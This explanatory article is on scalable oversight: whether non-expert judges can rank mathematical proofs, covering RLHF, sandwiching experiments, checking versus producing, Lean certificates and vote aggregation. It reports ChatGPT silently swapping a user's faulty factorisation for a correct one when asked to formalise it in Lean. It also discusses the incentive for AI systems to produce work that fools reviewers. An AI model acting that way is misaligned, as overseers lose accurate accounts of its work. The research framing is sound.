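# Can non-experts rank expert-level work? Comparing two proofs as a way to supervise AI

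## Ranking work one could not produce: the problem and the terms

Developers train many AI systems on comparisons, in which a person or another AI model looks at two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Training then shifts the system towards outputs like those chosen. This method assumes that the judge can tell which output is better. Most adults can do this for a polite email or a summary of a news story. Proofs, large programs and scientific analyses are harder, because the people available to judge them often could not have written them. A non-expert judge is a person or model that cannot reliably produce the work being judged.

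Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep supervision accurate when the work exceeds what the supervisor can judge unaided. One question in this field is whether non-expert judges can rank work they could not produce. Mathematical proofs are a convenient test case because mathematicians agree unusually often on whether a proof is correct, which lets researchers mark a judge's choice right or wrong.

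### Two arguments for one theorem

Take this statement about positive whole numbers: if 3 divides n² (that is, n² is a multiple of 3), then 3 divides n. Here is a polished argument for it.

> Let n be a positive integer divisible by 3. By the definition of divisibility, there exists an integer k such that n = 3k. Squaring both sides yields n² = 9k² = 3(3k²). Since 3k² is an integer, n² is divisible by 3. The divisibility of n² by 3 therefore corresponds exactly to that of n, which establishes the theorem. ∎

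And here is a clumsy one.

> Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then dividing n by 3 leaves 1 or 2, so n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Squaring 3k + 1 gives 9k² + 6k + 1. The first two terms are multiples of 3, so 1 is left over. Squaring 3k + 2 gives 9k² + 12k + 4, and 4 is 3 + 1, so 1 is left over again. Either way, n² isn't a multiple of 3. But we were told it was, so n must be a multiple of 3.

Only the clumsy argument proves the theorem, which states that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The polished argument assumes that 3 divides n and derives that 3 divides n². That is a good proof of the converse, but the argument's final sentence does not follow from it.

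Replacing 3 with 8 exposes the fault in the polished argument. Every line of its algebra still holds: n = 8k, so n² = 64k² = 8(8k²). But the theorem is false for 8. The University of Toronto's *Week 4* (2014), a set of course notes, gives the counterexample n = 4, since 8 divides 16 but not 4. Reasoning that works just as well for a false statement cannot have proved the true one. The clumsy argument fails for 8, as it should, because it now has to check seven remainders, and a number of the form 8k + 4 has the square 64k² + 64k + 16, which is divisible by 8.

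A reader who checks neither argument would probably choose the polished one. It introduces its variable, cites a definition, sets out its algebra in the usual order and closes with an end-of-proof mark. These are surface features, properties a reader can see without understanding the content, and the clumsy argument does worse on nearly all of them. Readers do rely on such features. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes earlier work by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments in a traditional two-column format and rejected correct proofs written as paragraphs.

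Light checking might not help either, because every equation in the polished argument is true and the fault lies in where the argument starts and ends. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003), an interview study that put this same theorem to undergraduates, uses the term "proof framework" for the opening and ending that a theorem's wording dictates. Here the framework starts by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and ends by concluding that n is a multiple of 3. Comparing the polished argument with this framework takes a few seconds and reveals the fault. But the clumsy argument does not match the framework either, since it opens by supposing that n is *not* a multiple of 3. A reader who knew only the framework, and not that a proof by contradiction can legitimately open this way, would reject both arguments.

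### Producing, checking and choosing

Producing a proof, deciding whether a given proof is correct, and choosing the better of two are different abilities. They overlap, but a person can have one without the others.

According to Selden and Selden, producing a proof generally requires more ideas to come to mind at the right moment than checking one does, and the prover often has to work from both ends towards the middle. A checker mostly reads from top to bottom, but sometimes has to build a small proof to see why a step holds. Someone with no idea how to begin proving the theorem about 3 could still test the clumsy argument on 7 and 8, find that 49 and 64 each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and then see why the algebra always gives that remainder.

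A judge who can check both proofs in a pair can pick the correct one when exactly one is correct, but a judge can also pick without checking either. Picking at random finds the correct proof half the time, and always picking the longer proof does better as long as the longer proof happens to be correct more often than not. The proof a judge picks may also be incorrect, because a judge comparing two incorrect proofs still has to pick one.

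Then there is the word "better", which can mean at least three things when the objects are proofs.

The strictest meaning is *correct*. A proof is correct if every step follows and it proves the stated theorem. The polished argument is incorrect because it does not prove the stated theorem.

*More nearly complete* is a matter of degree, and it matters most when both candidates are incorrect. One of the student arguments in Selden and Selden's study is essentially that n² = 3x, so n·n = 3x, and thus 3 divides n. It starts and ends in the right places but has nothing in between, and Selden and Selden note that filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. The clumsy argument with its 3k + 2 case deleted is also incorrect, but it is only a couple of lines of arithmetic short of a proof, and an expert would readily rank it higher.

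How much a proof may leave out also depends on its audience. A mathematician who takes it as known that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors could read the leap from n·n = 3x as an ordinary step. A marker in a first course on proofs would not, because that fact is close to the whole content of the exercise. Weber quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who discovered as a graduate student that each field has theorems and techniques its members use without proving them. An outsider has little way of knowing which ones they are.

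*Clearer* is the meaning a non-expert can most easily apply. Clarity matters because a confusing proof takes longer to check and makes checking mistakes more likely, but it is separate from correctness. Selden and Selden analyse an argument similar to the clumsy one above and count it as a proof, while remarking that its author could have written it more clearly.

A judge who is asked only "which is better?" has to give one answer for all three meanings of the word. Suppose the judge picks the polished argument because it reads well. That is a defensible verdict on clarity, but the record shows only a vote for the polished argument. Anyone who later uses the vote as evidence of mathematical correctness will count it in favour of an argument that does not prove the theorem.

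### How comparisons train a model

Preference-based training means training a model to produce outputs that judges prefer in comparisons. When the judges are human, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps, which developers normally repeat in rounds.

1. The model produces two outputs for the same task, for instance two attempts at a proof.
2. A judge compares them and records a preference.
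3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the accumulated comparisons to predict which output a judge would prefer. It gives any output a single number.
4. Developers train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

The third step turns choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the standard assumption is that a judge prefers A with probability

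P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices judges made. The formula doesn't include the judges' reasons. If a judge picks the polished argument over the clumsy one for any reason, fitting raises its score relative to the clumsy one's, along with the scores of whatever else the reward model treats as similar.

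Developers accept this indirect signal because for many tasks they cannot write down what they want as a formula. For this reason, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a "proxy signal". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) says RLHF is appealing because good behaviour is relatively easy to recognise, compared with demonstrating or specifying it. The same survey also lists the fact that people evaluate difficult tasks poorly among the method's fundamental problems, meaning those that no improvement within RLHF could fully remove. These claims can both be right because they describe different tasks. It is still unclear whether judges who could not have written a proof can recognise a good one, or whether proofs are among the tasks they evaluate poorly.

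The modern form of the method dates from 2017 and used non-experts from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and showed them pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors could prefer either clip, call them equal, or say they could not compare them. They typically answered in three to five seconds.

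On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, the task's built-in score. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of these tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be hard to judge. The best-known demonstration is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

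This is evidence that people can teach by comparison what they cannot do themselves, but it is unclear how far this carries over to proofs. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed upright. The original robotics benchmarks also penalised large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because the contractors could not have seen torques on video. A judge may also have trouble seeing whether a proof is correct, but researchers cannot drop correctness from the task.

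The 2017 method also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor had answered at random. Random errors favour neither side and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A consistent preference for polished writing biases the comparisons in one direction, and the 10% allowance does not correct for that bias.

### Testing a judge whose mistakes would go unseen

Christiano and colleagues could tell how well the contractors' choices had worked because the games and simulations already had scores, which they hid from the agents during training. Research on non-expert judges needs the same arrangement. If a task were beyond everyone, nobody could tell when the judge was wrong. So researchers pick tasks that the judge can't do but someone else can, and consult that person only at the end.

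This design is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked it out in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. It uses an AI model that is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may use any technique they like, but they may not get help from experts or consult anything experts have already written on the subject. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the result and compare it with what their own supervision would have achieved. A cheaper version replaces the experts with an answer key.

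Bowman and colleagues ran the simpler version on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams, and the other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. On the exam questions, they averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 66% at best. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. So people who could not answer reliably on their own were more accurate with an unreliable assistant than the assistant was by itself.

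They were also confidently wrong quite often. On the 84 exam questions where the participants' pooled answer reached the highest confidence level, it was right 81% of the time. The trial was also easier than the full design because participants saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a task beyond human experts could do. The results exclude one of the five participants in each group, who scored too well unaided to count as a non-expert. With only four people left on each task, the trial is better evidence that the design is workable than of how good non-expert supervision is.

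The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in everyday language but cannot review the resulting code, and uses expert supervision as the benchmark. To apply the design to proofs, researchers take pairs in which experts or an answer key have already established which proof is correct, withhold that verdict, and ask the judge which proof is correct.

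A test of this kind can measure how often a non-expert judge picks the proof an expert would pick. It does not measure what a model learns to write when training rewards it for having its proofs picked. High agreement with experts on the test does not guarantee that the model will learn to write good proofs, because training changes the proofs the judge sees next.

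## Why checking may need less skill than producing, and what a second proof adds

A judge who could not write a proof may still be able to check one, and most hopes for non-expert supervision depend on that difference. The generator-verifier gap is the amount by which a person or model is better at checking answers than at producing them. A non-expert judge needs checking to take less skill than producing, and arguments about the gap do not always separate this from checking taking less time. People often describe the gap in terms of time, as when a referee spends a week on a proof that took its author a year, but the referee may have needed the author's training to check it.

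### The case from games, phones and peer review

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. This helps only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it, and in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* Leike argues that it is, using examples from many fields. Spectators can follow a football match they could never play in, and shoppers compare phones they could not build. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the hours the staff work, and Leike reasons that if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

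He also appeals to computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly (in polynomial time), meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" can be confirmed by a short document that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, some answers are easy to check but hard to find, and searching for a formal proof of limited length is a problem of this kind.

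Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee is right. Most reviewers write such papers themselves, so the example shows that experts can check a paper in much less time than it takes to write one, but it is little evidence about what non-experts can do.

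The spectators and shoppers are closer to non-expert judges, but they get feedback on results. A match has a scoreboard, and a phone's owner soon finds out how long the battery lasts. Leike notes that buyers of nutritional supplements lack such feedback because they can't test what is in the bottle, and low-quality products flood the market. He also gives cases where the principle fails. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog picture. When an audience raised such cases, Leike replied in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that what matters is whether the principle fails for the tasks people care about, and he claimed that it holds for academic research.

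Two of his own caveats matter for proofs. An output built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. It is also unclear how much easier evaluation is than production without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer has to judge code without running it. Readers of a prose proof are always in that position, because they can't run it.

### Halting programs and piles of sand

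John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than producing. His example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A beginner can write one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, replied that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but deciding whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". Checking piles is still easier than making them, because the checker can ask for a taller one. In the same way, a checker can reject any program that does not obviously halt.

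Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the trouble. A checker has to handle every input that might arrive, and an adversary will look for the ones it gets wrong. Christiano then applied the gap between producing and checking a second time, to the search for flaws. He argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so AI systems can search for holes and people can confirm them. Another participant pointed out that confirming reported problems does not establish that no others remain.

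The halting example is a weak objection to checking proofs, because Wentworth's programmer hands over a program without reasons, whereas a proof consists of reasons. A referee can also reject any proof that is too hard to follow, but a judge forced to choose between two proofs can't reject both. Christiano's reply assumes that the checker can send work back, so it applies to comparisons only if the judge has a "neither" option, as the contractors had in the 2017 experiments. Judges who used that option would reject some correct proofs that are hard to follow. Leike thinks that kind of loss is acceptable, because a model can always make more attempts, while accepting bad work does lasting harm.

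The deeper disagreement is over whether selecting work that looks promising to a reviewer also selects work that fools the reviewer. This objection appears in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's essay proposing to automate alignment research, and Wentworth backs it with a counting argument about all the ten-page documents that a given reviewer would approve. Soundness is one more complicated condition for these documents to meet, and in a large space of possible documents, each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Sound documents would therefore be a tiny share of the convincing ones.

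Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors and gives much the same result however good the reviewer is. He took this as a sign that the count misses what matters. He thought that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work rapidly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and includes equally well-informed critics. Leike thought unaided people would probably accept some bad proposals, and put his hopes in people with AI assistance. All three accept that a clever text can fool a quick reader, but they disagree about how well a slower reader with help would do.

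### Checking without insight

Formal proof checking is the most favourable case for the generator-verifier gap. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if all the inferences conform. The kernel has no mathematical insight and could not find an interesting proof, but it can check proofs that none of the people using it could have written.

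Putting a proof into this form still takes work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures for its announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. Much of that time presumably went into writing the formal proof, which is also a kind of production.

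A person must also confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended. The formal version of the theorem about 3 has "3 divides n²" as the hypothesis and "3 divides n" as the conclusion. If somebody swaps them by mistake, the kernel will accept a formal version of the polished argument from the previous section, because that argument proves the converse. Every step is valid, so only a reader who compares the formal statement with the intended theorem will notice the mistake.

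This comparison takes much less time than reading the proof, but it can require more expertise. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of several quantum field theories, including pure Yang–Mills theory. Proving that this theory exists is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists initially held back the 1,147-page proof because they wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

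The committee has since released the Lean code with an assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept unless the prover also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, and others may read the result more generously. But his objection is about which theorem the code proves, so it would stand even if every line were correct. In this case the kernel has removed the need for skill in checking the steps, but judging whether they prove the right theorem still takes someone who knows the field.

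A Lean certificate can also fail to match the prose proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe giving ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but the user's argument is still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, an AI system has an incentive to replace a faulty argument instead of translating it.

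They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone judging the written proof learns from the Lean code only that the theorem is true, which doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

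### What a reader of prose has to supply

Formal proofs are easy to check because the author has to justify every step. Prose proofs leave gaps, since spelling out every step would make them impractically long. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, describes Weber and Alcock's account of what a reader must do to check a proof with such gaps. The unstated reason why one line follows from earlier ones is called a warrant. At each line, the reader must notice whether a warrant is needed, infer which one the author intended, and evaluate whether it is mathematically sound.

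The student argument in the previous section shows how hard it can be to check a single gap. It goes directly from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". A reader who takes this step for ordinary algebra won't notice that it needs a warrant. A reader who does notice has to infer one, and might settle on "a number that divides a product divides one of its factors". This is false, because 8 divides 4 × 4 but not 4. The correct warrant is that a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, but the fact that 3 is prime appears nowhere in the argument. To tell the two warrants apart, a reader has to either know the theorem about primes or think to test a number like 8.

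When a proof omits a warrant, the reason a step follows, a reader must produce it to fully check the step. This narrows the gap between checking and producing. The more warrants the author spells out, the more the reader only has to evaluate them, which non-experts have a better chance of doing.

Mathematicians do not always recover the author's warrant either. In Weber's study of how mathematicians read proofs, some filled a gap by trying examples or making their own informal argument. Inglis and Alcock observe that this presumably works only when the reader already believes the step. Rejecting a proof because of a bad warrant seems to require knowing which warrant the author intended. If they are right, accepting a step takes less knowledge than rejecting it, and a reader who knows little will tend to accept flawed proofs.

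Besides checking individual lines, readers can ask whether the main steps of an argument together prove the theorem, which Weber and Mejia-Ramos call "zooming out". Only a reader who does this will catch the fault in the polished argument. A later section reports how often people with different amounts of training get these judgements right.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results from an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results used about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre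 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, so somebody has to read the prose to check the rest.

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but that figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and errors come to light only in manuscripts that someone has read closely.

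Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean check. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would give readers some idea of how often the model succeeds.

Experts had trouble reading the manuscripts too. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a sensible way for a busy mathematician to treat unsolicited proofs, but it relies on surface features and would discard a correct proof that was badly written. Infobae, which relays these reactions,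 also cites Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

OpenAI has involved people more in other results. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to check the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At the specialists' request, OpenAI published the text and the Lean version straight away. OpenAI turned to some of the people best qualified to judge the result even though it already had a Lean version.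 Few problems have three such people available, and checking 372 families of results this way would require many more specialists.

### Two proofs of one theorem, or proofs of opposite claims

So far the reader has had one proof at a time. What a second proof adds depends on what it claims to prove.

Two proofs of the same theorem can both be correct or both be wrong, and if the theorem is false, both must be wrong. A reader who finds an error in one therefore learns nothing from it about whether the other is correct. The pair can still help when the proofs contradict each other along the way. Suppose two proofs both conclude that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative, but one factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the other as (x − 1)²(x + 1). The factorisations cannot both be right, and substituting x = 0 into the original expression and each factorisation shows which is wrong. The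 disagreement shows the reader where to look, even if they had not suspected an error.

If both proofs contain the same mistake, a reader comparing them won't find a disagreement there. This is a risk when a single model writes both, or when one proof builds on the other. The same sign error invalidated all three of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts, and a reader who found them consistent with each other would have been falsely reassured.

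If one document claims to prove a statement and another claims to prove its negation, the reader knows before starting that at least one of them contains an error, assuming mathematics is consistent. Sometimes one proof is also far easier to check than the other. For the polished argument with 8 in place of 3, the opposing proof can be just "n = 4". A reader who missed the fault in the argument can check that counterexample in seconds, and it settles the question.

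This works well because the opponent needed only a single counterexample. When the general claim is true, no counterexample exists, so the opponent can offer only a flawed argument or something that isn't really a counterexample. A reader who dismisses it still may not know whether the original proof is correct, since both documents may be wrong.

Preference-based training normally compares two responses to the same task, so two attempts at a theorem usually argue for the same conclusion. To get proofs of opposite claims, developers have to request them, for instance by asking one model to prove a statement and another to refute it.

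### A judge with two competing documents

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, has an exact version of the judge who reads two opposing documents. It is a class of problems called S₂ᵖ, which Ran Canetti defined in the 1990s, as did Alexander Russell and Ravi Sundaram independently. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm V. It receives a yes-or-no question x, a document y arguing for "yes" and a document z arguing for "no", and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Both documents must be short, meaning that their length is at most polynomial in the length of x. A problem belongs to S₂ᵖ if some such V satisfies two conditions:

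- when the true answer is yes, some y makes V(x, y, z) = 1 for every z;
- when the true answer is no, some z makes V(x, y, z) = 0 for every y.

In words, the side that is right always has a document that wins against anything the other side could submit. Theorists have located the class between two others:

P^NP ⊆ S₂ᵖ ⊆ ZPP^NP

P^NP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an imaginary helper that correctly answers any NP question. ZPP^NP also lets the algorithm make random choices, as long as it never gives a wrong answer and takes polynomial time on average. The left-hand inclusion means that two competing documents are enough to solve every problem in P^NP. The right-hand inclusion means that a ZPP^NP algorithm can solve any problem that the two documents make solvable, which limits their benefit.

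A standard example shows where the benefit comes from. A satisfying assignment is a choice of 0 or 1 (false or true) for each variable that makes a logical formula true. Take this formula:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

Its satisfying assignments, in the order x₁x₂x₃, are 010, 011 and 100. Read as binary numbers, they are 2, 3 and 4. The question is whether the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1. The largest is 100, so the answer is no.

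Now suppose the judge sees only a document in favor of "yes", and it contains 011. The judge can confirm that 011 satisfies the formula and ends in 1, but not that it is the largest. With three variables the judge could try all eight possibilities, but with 300 there are far too many. No known kind of short document would settle the question in general. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that. The algorithm OpenAI announced against the exponential time hypothesis doesn't change this, since even by OpenAI's account it does not run in polynomial time.

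A second document containing 100 resolves the difficulty. The judge checks that both assignments satisfy the formula, sees that 100 is larger than 011, and answers according to its last digit. In general, the judge discards any assignment that fails the formula, takes the larger of what is left, and reports its last digit, or answers "no" if nothing is left. Whichever side is right can submit the true largest assignment, and no rival can beat it. The judge doesn't learn how to find that assignment or prove that it is the largest.

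In this precise sense, choosing between two documents can do more than checking one, but this depends on two assumptions that rarely hold for prose proofs.

The judge's check must be exact. Suppose the judge tends to overlook the formula's last condition, "not x₁ or not x₃". The side arguing for "yes" can then submit 101, which breaks only that condition. It is larger than 100 and ends in 1, so the judge answers "yes" and the correct document loses. A single condition that the judge tends to miss is enough, because the side arguing for the wrong answer can exploit it. A reader who misses unstated warrants in prose can be misled in many places, and the rule "take the larger" has no equivalent for two essays about a theorem. Judges who are allowed to question the two sides can in theory settle harder problems than those in S₂ᵖ, and a later section covers how well this works in practice.

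The definition also guarantees only that a winning document exists, not that anyone will find it. Two samples from one model are not the strongest possible case for each side, and the model may be unable to produce the winning document. If the side arguing for "no" finds only 010, then 011 beats it, and the judge gives the wrong answer despite checking every condition correctly.

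## From single comparisons to a ranking: what votes can and cannot correct

A judge who sometimes picks the worse proof can still be useful if other people judge the same pair, because pooling many comparisons cancels some kinds of mistake. The standard way of pooling comparisons comes from psychology and is about a century old.

### Turning comparisons into scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement. He assumed that an item doesn't strike a judge the same way every time. Its perceived quality varies around an average, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If A and B have average perceived qualities m(A) and m(B), then

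P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived qualities, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal averages give 50%, and a lead of s gives 84%. Thurstone could use this to measure things with no physical scale, such as how serious people consider different crimes.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and

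P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

If we write π(A) as e^{r(A)}, this becomes the reward-model formula given earlier. Fitting a reward model therefore means fitting a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a neural network.

Three proofs are enough to show how the fitting works. Suppose 30 judges compare each pair. They prefer A to B 20 times, B to C 20 times, and A to C 21 times. The first two results suggest that A is twice as strong as B and B twice as strong as C. That would make A four times as strong as C and predict 24 wins for A over C, but A won only 21, so no strengths reproduce all three results exactly. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that make each proof's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A has 41 wins, B has 30 and C has 19. If B's strength is 1 and A's is s, then by symmetry C's is 1/s, and A's wins give the equation

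30 · s/(1 + s) + 30 · s²/(1 + s²) = 41

The solution is s ≈ 1.68, so the strengths are about 1.68, 1 and 0.59. With these strengths, A should beat B 18.8 times and C 22.2 times. These figures are a compromise, because no set of strengths matches all the results exactly.

Because each item gets a single score, judges don't have to compare every pair. In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to rank 150 mathematics problems at a time by relevance to another problem. Instead of comparing all 11,175 pairs, they ran a 20-round Swiss tournament, which mostly pairs items of similar standing. This takes 1,500 comparisons if every item is compared once per round. A later section covers tournaments between proofs.

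A single number per item can also hide real disagreement. Suppose a third of the judges care most about correctness and rank the proofs A, B, C. Another third care most about completeness and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care most about clarity and rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The fitted strengths are all equal, just as they would be if the judges chose at random.

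### What repetition corrects

Suppose each vote on a pair is right with probability 0.6 and the votes are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The same calculation gives about 85% for a majority of 25 and about 98% for a majority of 101. If each vote is right more than half the time, enough votes can bring accuracy as close to 100% as needed. In Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Stanford researcher Russell Yang notes that even if each judge is only 51% accurate, the pooled ranking converges on the right one as independent judges are added. This is true, but getting a single pair right 95% of the time would take about 6,800 such votes.

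Independent votes are also hard to get. Asking one AI model to compare the same two proofs 101 times gives 101 votes, but if the model cannot follow a step, it will probably fail to follow it every time. Repeated sampling removes only the part of the model's error that varies between answers. People who learned from the same textbooks may also miss the same errors.

### What repetition leaves in place

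A simple model separates the errors that cancel from those that don't:

perceived quality = true quality + w × surface features + noise

The weight w measures how strongly surface features such as fluency and layout sway the judge. The noise varies from vote to vote with mean zero, so averaging over more votes shrinks the noise toward zero but leaves the surface term unchanged.

Suppose that, of the two arguments about divisibility by 3 in the first section, the clumsy proof leads by 1 point in true quality, the polished argument leads by 2 points in surface features, and w is 0.7. On average, judges perceive a difference of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the polished argument seems better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each vote goes to the clumsy proof about 40% of the time. Adding votes makes the wrong result more likely, since a majority of 25 votes picks the clumsy proof only about 15% of the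 time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

Judges can differ in how much polish sways them. Pooling averages out these differences, so a varied panel is better than one person voting repeatedly, but the panel's average w remains. Researchers can cancel some shared habits by design, for example by showing each pair in both orders if judges tend to favour whichever proof they see first. Polish is harder to cancel because it is part of the proof.

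In practice, surface features will mislead judges on some pairs and not on others. Suppose each vote is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of pairs and with probability 0.4 on the remaining 20%. A single vote is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of the time. This is what happens with more votes:

| Votes per pair | Right on the 80% | Right on the misleading 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
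| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Going from 25 votes to 101 slightly lowers accuracy. The 25-vote panel already gets almost all the easier pairs right, so more votes barely help there. On the misleading pairs, a majority sometimes picks the better proof by luck, but this happens much less often with 101 votes. With unlimited votes, every panel would pick the wrong proof on the misleading pairs, which make up a fifth of the total.

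Reliability is how closely a group of judges would reproduce its own ranking if the exercise were repeated. It is very high in this example, where two separate panels of 101 would make the same choice on about 99% of pairs, although each panel agrees with experts on only about 80%. A misleading pair splits about 60–40 in favour of the wrong proof, but a harder, fair pair can produce the same split in favour of the right one, so only a verdict from outside the panel can tell them apart.

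### When comparing beats scoring

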